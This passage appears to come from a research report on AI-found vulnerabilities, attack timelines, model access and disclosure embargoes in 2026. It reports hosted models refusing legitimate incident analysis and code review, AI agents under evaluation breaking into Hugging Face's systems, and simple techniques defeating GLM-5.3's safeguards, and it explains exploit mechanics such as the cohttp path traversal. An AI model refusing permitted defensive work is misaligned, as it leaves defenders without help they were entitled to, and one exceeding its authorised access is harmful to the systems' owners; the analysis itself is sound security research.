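| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing, for vulnerabilities listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 to 2025 | 2 to 5 days in 2026, for records up to mid-July |
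| VulnCheck's catalogue | Median time from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of an attack | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Mandiant, Google's incident response firm | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 | −7 days in 2025 |

Lbath and colleagues find no trend in CISA's catalogue. Of the vulnerabilities listed each year, between 24% and 30% were added on or before the day of their CVE record. The 90-day limit makes the years comparable, but it excludes slow cases such as the Ray browser vulnerability, which CISA listed almost nine months after disclosure.

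CISA's catalogue is also far from complete. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities. Garrity reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue.

VulnCheck's own median fell by a third, and Garrity concludes that attackers are getting faster, but growth in the number of recent vulnerabilities could also explain the fall. The median covers every vulnerability whose exploitation VulnCheck confirmed in the period, including old ones. If attackers have twice as many recent vulnerabilities to choose from, the ones they use will tend to be newer even if nobody works any faster. The number exploited within 31 days of publication barely changed, which supports this explanation. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the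 two years before.

Mandiant's figure is negative because the average attack it observed in 2025 began a week before the patch. Most of the fall had happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI discovery cannot have caused that part. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future as saying that the average time to exploit a vulnerability dropped from 72 hours to 24 in a year. An average that short probably covers a much narrower group of vulnerabilities than VulnCheck's.

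Public exploit code has not appeared sooner either. Lbath and colleagues put the median delay after the CVE record at 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Part of their data comes from GitHub. Peterson (2026) warns in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common there and that many supposed exploits contain no exploit code. A fake posted immediately could lower the median, while an empty write-up of an obscure vulnerability could raise it by adding a late date where there should be none.

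### Why more discoveries have not brought faster attacks

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged times, and the records cannot show which is right. Defenders may have handled more vulnerabilities, and more severe ones, at the same pace as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't record.

Some evidence suggests that defenders have adapted. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, moved to a two-week cycle of stable updates because AI was finding so many bugs. Oracle and Microsoft also shipped far more fixes. Even so, a Microsoft manager said in May that engineers were in "a mad dash" because Claude Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished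 by Techdirt. In April alone, Mythos Preview had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Users also have to install the fixes, and Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

Better defence would not explain the unchanged times very well, because they are measured up to the first known attack, which requires only one unpatched machine. Prompt patching should reduce the number of victims, but it would have to be almost universal to delay the first attack.

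The second reading fits the times in CISA's catalogue better. Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI have shown that AI models can turn public fixes into working attacks, in Anthropic's case within hours, yet nobody has attributed a measurable share of real intrusions to AI. Attackers may have little need for AI while old vulnerabilities and stolen passwords still work. The times in the catalogue also cannot fall much further, since the median is already a few days.

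Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days, which attackers use before the vendor knows of them, rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Subtracting zero-days from each total leaves roughly 31 vulnerabilities that were already public for all of 2025 and 53 for eight months of 2026, more than twice the monthly rate.

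The researchers say attackers may be using AI to study patches and write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Attacks remain rare relative to the number of disclosures. Google saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to VulnCheck's overall figure of 1.4%.

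VulnCheck identified 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI products, many of which are open source. On VulnCheck's machines running Langflow, attackers stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other systems. CISA had not listed either of the two Langflow vulnerabilities they used, so an operator who patched only what CISA listed would have left both open.

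## What access discovery requires: code, weights, running systems and AI models

Most of the credits in 2026 went to finders who had never appeared in a public record before. How much a newcomer can find depends on what they can access. Anyone can read open-source code, but some faults appear only on a running server with a model loaded. Testing someone else's server requires permission, and AI companies have offered some of their most capable models only to selected users.

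### Source code

Dong and colleagues tested InfraScope using public repositories, published advisories and an open-weight model. They needed no project's permission, and they could run proofs of concept in isolated containers without accessing anyone else's server. Attackers can do the same, and maintainers cannot know who is reading their code.

A finder with the source code can discover attacks that they would be unlikely to guess. Pluto found the vulnerability in Transformers by reading the library's source. Someone who could only send models to a hosted copy would have had to guess both the name of a private setting and the kind of value that made the library download code. Source code also helps a finder rule out attacks. InfraScope can use it to check whether another protection blocks an attack, whereas a finder without the code can only try the attack.

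If a company distributes a program without its source code, finders can still analyse the binary, the version that the computer runs, but this takes more effort. A hosted service gives them only its responses, though they can still find vulnerabilities. XBOW's AI agent reported vulnerabilities to bounty programmes, many of which cover live websites. By June 2025 the programmes had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine, according to Lbath and colleagues. That share covers only what the agent reported, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed.

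Closed services also contain open-source components, which finders can study on their own machines. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron reached accounts inside OpenAI in July 2026. They started with OpenAI's help forum, which runs on the open-source program Discourse. They had examined Discourse before and did not consider it an easy target, so they looked at the software it depends on. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial AI model, inspect a copy of Discourse's container image, and it found that an image-handling library there lacked some security fixes.

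The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without documenting the change as a security fix. Discourse installed an older version that still contained the problem, so someone who read only the library's latest source code would have missed it. Someone who searched only AI projects would also have missed this route into an AI company, because neither Discourse nor the library is AI software.

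Source code does not show how operators have configured the software. Someone reading Ray's code could find that it had no login, but not how many clusters were on the open internet.

### Weights and hardware

Reading vLLM's code would probably not have revealed most of the faults that GRIEF found, because they appear only when several requests overlap. Zhao and colleagues needed their own server, a graphics processor and a model whose weights they could download. A very small model was enough because the faults were in the server's bookkeeping.

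These faults would be very hard to detect on a hosted service. A customer who got one of the wrong sums described earlier would have blamed the model's arithmetic. Showing that the server was at fault requires repeating the whole sequence of requests, but people outside the company cannot control what other customers send. They also cannot read the server's record of its cache, which GRIEF uses. A customer might notice a slowdown but could not easily tell whether a fault or heavy traffic caused it.

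Such tests could also harm people if a finder ran them on a public service, where GRIEF's slowdown would have left paying customers waiting instead of test clients.

Downloaded weights also make a result easier to repeat, because a provider cannot change or withdraw them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this stability among the benefits of open-weight models. Stability matters most for vulnerabilities that an attacker exploits through a model, as in Langroid, where the model has to write a malicious expression. A proof of concept that works with a hosted model may fail after the provider updates the model. The maintainer then cannot tell whether the vulnerability is gone or the model has become harder to manipulate.

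Hardware limits what many finders can test. Llama.cpp runs on a laptop, but large inference systems spread their work over several machines with expensive processors. Some of vLLM's bugs are in code for a single family of image models, so a finder who runs only a small text model would never trigger them. Volunteers can imitate a cluster by running several programs on one computer, but that will not reproduce every fault.

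Most published vulnerabilities require none of this equipment. A finder can demonstrate a malicious PyTorch checkpoint, Ray's missing login or LMCache's use of pickle without a model generating any output. Ma and colleagues found very few vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit only through a language model. Faults in caching and scheduling may still be more common than public records suggest, since few finders have tested for them.

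### Running systems and permission

Open-source licences let people run software and attack their own copies. Attacking someone else's server without permission can be a crime, even if the finder means well. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing intended to improve security and designed to avoid harm. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and other countries have their own laws.

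Bug bounty programmes give finders permission to test particular systems, known as the programme's scope. Many also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. A company can make this promise only on its own behalf, so if another firm hosts part of the service, a finder may need that firm's permission too.

The Hacktron researchers went beyond the scope of OpenAI's programme. Discourse, the company behind the forum software, hosts OpenAI's forum. Early on 25 July the researchers gained administrative control of the live forum, and they reported this through OpenAI's bounty programme a few hours later. That afternoon they used a mistake in OpenAI's own sign-in system to enter employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to internal code. To prove they had this access without reading anything sensitive, they opened a harmless pull request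 in OpenAI's main code repository. They then alerted people they knew at the company and stopped testing.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. The researchers reported the forum vulnerability to Discourse the same day, and Discourse published an advisory three days later. On 1 September OpenAI paid them $6,500. It said that its programme explicitly excluded testing the forum, and that the payment was for the finding on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse".

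The researchers could have confirmed the library's vulnerability on their own copy of Discourse, but the sign-in mistake existed only in OpenAI's running service. If they had stopped at the library, OpenAI might not have learned that its employees' accounts were exposed. But by continuing, they entered accounts without their owners' consent and relied on their own judgement that they would do no harm. Some bounty programmes make this conflict worse by asking for evidence of a concrete effect, as GitHub's now does, because the most convincing evidence is often inside the live system.

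The bounty was small for the work of three specialists who had been studying leading AI companies for a few months. Hacktron sells security services, so the publicity was probably worth more to it than the money. A volunteer with no business to promote would have had less reason to take the legal risk.

In November OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, more than 26 times what Hacktron received (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). A higher reward does not give finders permission to test an excluded system. OpenAI also plans a security sprint in which outside researchers will work with AI. The sprint could improve access more than the higher reward if it covers systems that the ordinary programme excludes. Huntr's current contests avoid the permission problem because they take place on Huntr's own systems.

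### Four levels of access to AI systems

The AI model that Hacktron used was a commercial product. Lbath and colleagues sort AI systems for vulnerability research into four tiers according to who can use them:

- **Lab:** only the organisation that built the system.
- **Partner:** selected partners, or customers who buy it through a sales contact.
- **Public:** anyone who signs up.
- **Open weights:** anyone who downloads the model.

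The tier depends on the whole system. If a company builds a private search tool around a public model, the tool belongs in the lab tier, because outsiders can use the model but not the tool.

For each tier, the researchers looked for the first system that could complete a task on real software without human help. They call a system "capable" if most of its results hold up, and "expert" if its results hold up as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate is known. The table shows how many months passed between the first such system in any tier and the first in each tier.

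| Task | Public, capable | Open weights, capable | Public, expert | Open weights, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerability | 5.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Confirm that it is real | 2.3 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Write a fix | 0.2 | 9.5* | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| Check a fix | 6.4 | 11.8* | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |

\* Based on benchmarks or inference, without direct evidence from real software.

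These delays are probably overestimates, because they run to the first documented use of a system, and someone may have used a similar one earlier without publishing the results. Some estimates also depend heavily on one source. Without the earliest source at either end, the 8.9-month delay for public expert systems could be anywhere from 0.2 to 9.7 months.

Open-weight models can now do much of a finder's work. By April 2026, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported vulnerabilities that Google's Chrome team confirmed. In October, a published tool used DeepSeek V4 Pro on a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

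Restricted models still have one documented advantage. Mythos Preview achieved expert accuracy on code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years, and no public or open-weight system has yet been shown to do this. The advantage probably matters less for AI software, where many projects are new and nobody has searched them thoroughly. InfraScope's findings required only an open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) similarly reported in June that, for software in general, researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, which often cost more and was harder to get.

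### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several organisations have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with security tests instead of waiting for documented discoveries. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight one, then compare the two release dates.

In July AISI published results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or analysing a binary, the two models performed like closed models released four to five months before them. AISI also tested them on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

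The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the model's security skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched.

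| Source | Open-weight models tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI, September 2026, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | Record-setting models since 2024 | About 8 |
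| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

Lbath and colleagues averaged the gap over almost three years, so if it has narrowed, the current gap is shorter than their figure. Most of these tests measure attacking skills more than the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities in source code, so they are only a rough guide to what a finder can do.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with a restricted model, Mythos Preview, and concludes that both have strong capabilities for building complete exploits. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts on a benchmark of browser engine vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of its attempts. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference is about eight exploits, which could easily be chance. Z.ai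 released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

### The case for restricting capable models

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their main concern was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack, rather than discovery alone.

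The restriction gave defenders a few months' head start, but that helps only if maintainers fix what the defenders find. By November, maintainers had fixed only a small share of Glasswing's open-source findings, and attackers could by then look for the rest with GLM-5.3.

Restricting access also lets a company that hosts a model monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. AISI points out that once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer cannot recall them. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells those models, so it has an interest in this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models.

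Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, a model it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The partners had time to report problems with the model, but most maintainers could not have fixed much of their own software that quickly.

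### The case against

Critics of restriction argue that attackers will get similar models anyway. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls, make a narrower objection to restricting American models without a plan for comparable open models from other countries. They argue that American defenders would lose tools while Chinese companies supplied everyone else.

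Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. The argument suits Z.ai's business, but it applies well to AI software, where a one-maintainer project may be as exposed as a large company and is much less likely to be selected as a partner. Restricting exploit-building also affects legitimate finders, because maintainers increasingly ask them for a working proof of concept.

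*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in July opposing a ban on open-weight models, and that OpenAI and Google joined later. Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia also led a new alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence. Several of these companies would lose business under a ban, so their signatures are weak evidence about how risky open-weight models are.

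There is little evidence on whether restriction prevents attacks. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how identity checks affect misuse. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert describes it as the moment when the risks of AI models began to materialise, but the disclosures do not show that open-weight models were responsible.

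The evidence on delays supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. A delay of a few months can help defenders who are ready to use the time, but a model released to partners in April offered little exclusive protection by September. AI software has many unexamined projects and familiar mistakes, so wide access to a fairly good model may help finders more than narrow access to the best one. Wide access will also help attackers, and nobody has measured which group it helps more.

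### When hosted models refuse: Hugging Face's response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to work out what the intruders had done. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

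Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no stolen passwords or other attack data had to leave its systems. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. More capable models existed, but for this job it mattered more that GLM-5.2 would process the material.

This was an investigation of an attack, not a search for vulnerabilities. But finders can run into the same obstacle when they ask a hosted model to build a proof of concept, because the request may look just like preparation for an attack. A verification scheme for trusted users may help, but only if finders are approved before they need it. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

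Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has made a broader claim for open models, saying the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's case supports the modest claim that defenders with skilled staff and suitable hardware can benefit from open weights, but many hospitals and small open-source projects have neither.

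### What maintainers can apply for

Maintainers of well-known projects have the most options for access. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it gave the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Few of the new agent frameworks would count as critical software.

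*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that organisations can also register to use the OpenAI and Anthropic models that are best at exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic expanded its registration programme, the Cyber Verification Program, in October. A volunteer who maintains a project alone may find it harder to qualify than a company with a security department.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner requires less from the maintainer because Anthropic runs the search. Its entry conditions exclude most new projects. These conditions protect maintainers from more work than they can manage, but also leave out software that nobody has examined.

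Anyone can use an open-weight model without applying for access, though running one at home may be impractical. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most volunteers would have to pay a hosting company to run the model and send that company their data.

Hosting can be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for the same amount of text, but the cheapest model did not get as far.

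### What each kind of access exposes

Finders often combine several kinds of access. Hacktron, for example, used a commercial AI model to examine open-source packages, then accessed a live service to find the sign-in mistake.

| Access | Vulnerabilities it exposes | Example | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Missing checks, unsafe deserialization, injection and variants of known mistakes | The route from ms-swift's web page to `torch.load` | Operators' settings, and faults that depend on timing |
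| Installed packages | Known mistakes whose fixes never reached users | The outdated library in Discourse's container image | Mistakes in an operator's private code |
| Weights and a server of one's own | Corrupted caches, severe slowdowns, and attacks that work through a model's output | vLLM's wrong answers to arithmetic problems | Faults that appear only on large clusters |
| A running service, with permission | Exposed interfaces, sign-in mistakes and unsafe settings | The mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system | Faults that leave no sign in the service's responses |
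| A capable AI model | Subtle or old mistakes in software that the finder can already examine | Mythos Preview's findings in heavily audited code | Whether the maintainer will accept the finding as a vulnerability |

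## When to publish: the arguments over embargoes

An embargo keeps a vulnerability secret for a time so that maintainers can write a fix before attackers learn of the problem, but it also leaves users unaware of the danger. An embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the vulnerability before the fix comes out. In 2026 several experienced maintainers argued that AI had made it likely that someone else would. Most of their evidence concerns open-source software in general.

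### How likely is a second finder?

Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the share that others find within *t* days depends on the yearly rate *r*:

share = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365)

With *r* at 5.7% and *t* at 90 days, this gives about 1.4%. The table compares that with two higher rates, both invented for illustration.

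| Found by others in a year | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (older estimate) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 60% (invented) | 1.7% | 3.5% | 20% |
| 95% (invented) | 5.6% | 10.9% | 52% |

At the older rate, a 90-day embargo almost always holds. At 60% a year, it would fail one time in five, and maintainers would have to finish a fix in just under six days to keep the risk as low as it was for 90 days at the older rate.

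Nobody has published a current rate of rediscovery, and a single average would hide differences between kinds of bug. Some mistakes are so familiar that every AI tool reports them, probably including unprotected uses of pickle in AI software. Others, probably including the cache faults that GRIEF found in vLLM, need an unusual test that few people run. The second finder may also be another well-meaning researcher, whose duplicate report does no harm, so the table overstates the risk from attackers.

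### Are vulnerability reports still special?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Go, a programming language developed at Google, taught new team members that they could ignore most feedback but not vulnerability reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he explains that the finder was offering two scarce things, an insight the maintainers lacked and silence until a fix was ready. In return, the maintainers owed the finder a prompt answer and public credit.

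Valsorda thinks maintainers and attackers can now run the same models and get much the same list of suspected bugs. The hard part, in his view, is working out which ones are real, and an unknown outsider can't help much with that. A few days before publishing the post that makes this argument, he had said that curl's month without vulnerability reports went too far. By the time he wrote the post, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way for a maintainer to protect users.

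He gives no figures, and his point about triage can also support the opposite conclusion. If attackers have long lists of suspected bugs and can't tell which are real, publishing a confirmed report would show them one that is. So his argument works well for raw findings that any model would produce, but less well for a vulnerability that someone has confirmed with a working proof of concept.

### The Linux kernel's rule

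The Linux kernel has turned a similar view into policy. The developer Willy Tarreau wrote new guidance on security bugs that arrived with version 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". It explains that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

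Linus Torvalds had asked for this rule in May 2026, arguing on the kernel's mailing list that a bug anyone can find with standard AI tools is not a secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed after two weeks of duplicate reports. Secrecy was causing some of the duplication. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* points out that people who write to a private list can't see what others have already sent.

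Under the Linux kernel's rule, finders should say that they have a reproducer (its term for a proof of concept) without posting it, and send it privately if a maintainer asks. Anyone unsure whether a bug affects security should report it privately. If a bug is still secret, the developers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare large rollouts. That period starts when the fix is ready, whereas the usual 90-day period starts when the bug is reported.

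The Linux kernel documentation gives another argument for openness that does not depend on AI. A small closed group may produce a worse fix because it may overlook a legitimate use of the code or lack the machines to test the change properly.

In *Documentation*, posted to the same mailing list, Peisach (2026) objected that a bug anyone could find is not yet widely known, and that a public report shows attackers where to look. He gave the example of Dirty Frag, a kernel vulnerability that became public with its own website before it had a patch or a CVE number. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a codebase contains only so many bugs.

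The kernel team sees the reports it receives, but it has not published a count of how many AI-found bugs are reported more than once. The kernel is also one of the programs most heavily searched for bugs. A new agent framework that two people have examined will get far fewer duplicate reports, so its maintainers should check whether they get any before copying the kernel's rule.

### PHP: three finders in 13 days

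The best-documented collision involves PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. One PHP vulnerability, CVE-2026-109618, occurs when a request reaches PHP's memory limit while PHP is still preparing data. PHP can then leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid, which corrupts memory and may let an outsider run code on the server.

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing a different issue found by an external audit. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The security team needed consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months.

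On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the same fault to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz reported it on 24 August, five days after finding it using its own tool with models from Google and OpenAI, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces.

No outsider reported the PHP vulnerability for two years, and then three reports arrived in 13 days. This fits the view that AI tools lead people to find the same things at the same time. The overlap between Calif and OpenAI is slightly weaker evidence for this view because Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI is involved. Wiz's report is better evidence of independent discovery. But the PHP case became famous because the reports coincided, so it can't show how often such coincidences happen.

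The rest of the story supports embargoes. The fix took 71 days from Calif's report, with paid staff eventually working through weekends. If Calif had published on 11 August, attackers would have had those ten weeks to exploit a vulnerability in one of the most common pieces of software on the web. At the invented rate of 60% a year, the chance of someone else finding the vulnerability within 71 days is about 16%, whereas publication would certainly have revealed it to others.

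The embargo broke on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the two CVE numbers in the release began to circulate online without technical details. The project announced the problem that evening and brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies of it helped others write exploits. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on release day.

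InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. That would be about 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked. Either someone had found the vulnerability independently or information about it had already got out, so the PHP Foundation may be too generous in saying that disclosure worked well until the leak.

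### Is a rumour enough?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, makes a stronger claim than Valsorda. He argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security* (2026) that attackers no longer need any details of a vulnerability, because an AI agent can find it once told roughly where to look.

His example is a path traversal in cohttp, a web library for OCaml. In a web address, `%2f` stands for a slash. The library removed any `../`, which means "go up one folder", before it turned `%2f` back into a slash. An attacker who wrote `..%2f` could therefore avoid the removal and read files outside the website's folder. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August and the public pull request with the fix to 14 August.

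Before reviewing the proposed fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to look for problems in how the code handled paths. It refused on security grounds, but the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related bugs, and his agent built a working exploit in under a minute. About ten minutes after he opened the pull request, his website began receiving requests that attempted the same attack.

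The requests are weak evidence. Encoded path traversal is an old attack that scanners try on websites every day, so some of the requests would have arrived anyway. If they were a response to the pull request, they followed a public fix, not a rumour. The private test is more convincing, although a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested that a model told about an invented path traversal might well find a real one too. In that case an attacker learns little from the rumour, and the real problem is how many such bugs exist.

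An older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites suggests that details do help attackers. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had the CVE description and only one when it did not. Current models would surely exploit more than one without the description, but a gap of that size is still a reason to keep descriptions private until users can install a fix.

He also lists two attacks that quickly followed publication. Attackers tried to exploit marimo, a notebook program for Python, nine hours after its advisory came out, although no proof of concept was public. For Langflow, the delay was 20 hours. As far as anyone knows, secrecy had protected users of both programs until the advisories came out, but almost nobody installs an update within nine hours.

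### What maintainers and users need the time for

Volunteers need an embargo more than PHP's paid staff did. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. If all the reports had been public on arrival, attackers would have decided which problems he had to fix first.

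Users also need time to install a fix, and slow organisations take months after its release. An embargo doesn't cover those months, so shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 would affect only the smaller part of many users' exposure. The shorter deadline could still determine whether a fix exists when attacks begin.

Madhavapeddy cites Mandiant's average to say that exploitation now comes before the patch. But most of the fall in that average came too early for AI to explain it, and Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. These findings are a fair reply to the claim that embargoes have already collapsed, but they are less reassuring about the future because those records count only attacks that somebody noticed.

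### Fixes that attackers can read first

An open-source project can keep a report secret, but it usually has to publish the fix as code. If the fix appears in the public repository before the release, attackers can study it while users have nothing to install. This gap lasted about a week for cohttp, counting from the pull request, and two days for Transformers.

Describing a security fix vaguely no longer hides much. Another commenter on Hacker News had built a tool that monitors public code changes for unannounced security fixes, and said that models of the GPT-5.5 class spotted them quite reliably. The commenter is anonymous and gave no figures, but comparing two versions of a program is an old technique, and AI has mainly made it easier.

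Some fixes never reach a release. Developers usually make changes on a project's main branch and must then copy the important ones into the version that people install, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who says he found thousands of security fixes that were on the main branch but missing from the latest release. Often the code change named the security advisory it belonged to, so an attacker could find the fix by searching for the advisory's number.

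Nisimi's total comes from automated scanning by a company that sells security products, and it may include changes that don't matter in practice. But his explanation is believable. Backporting is manual work that requires knowing which versions the project still supports, and small teams would rather write features. Many agent frameworks have small teams and release often, so they could easily make the same mistake.

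A project can avoid the problem by preparing the fix in private and publishing it together with the release. Craig-Wood does this for rclone, but he has to keep a dozen separate fixes up to date and merge them all at once. He considered publishing each fix as soon as it was ready, just to make the work easier, but decided against it for now.

### One project's advisory, another project's vulnerability

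An embargo normally covers a single project, even though a mistake in AI software often has variants in other projects. When LLaMA-Factory's vulnerability became public, its advisory also described a weakness in ms-swift, without naming that project. The maintainers of ms-swift had neither an embargo nor a warning.

Attackers can make that connection with ordinary tools, since InfraScope found the ms-swift variant using an open-weight model. A careful finder could search for variants before publishing and tell every affected project at the same time. This would close part of the gap, but more people would know the secret, and the whole group would have to wait for its slowest member. PHP's embargo leaked even though it covered only one project and a handful of companies.

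A reasonable compromise would be for the finder to search the few projects most like the original for the same flaw, warn their maintainers privately, and set one disclosure date for everybody. The finder should expect some maintainers not to answer, and those who do shouldn't have to delay releasing a finished fix while waiting for the rest.

### Which option suits which vulnerability?

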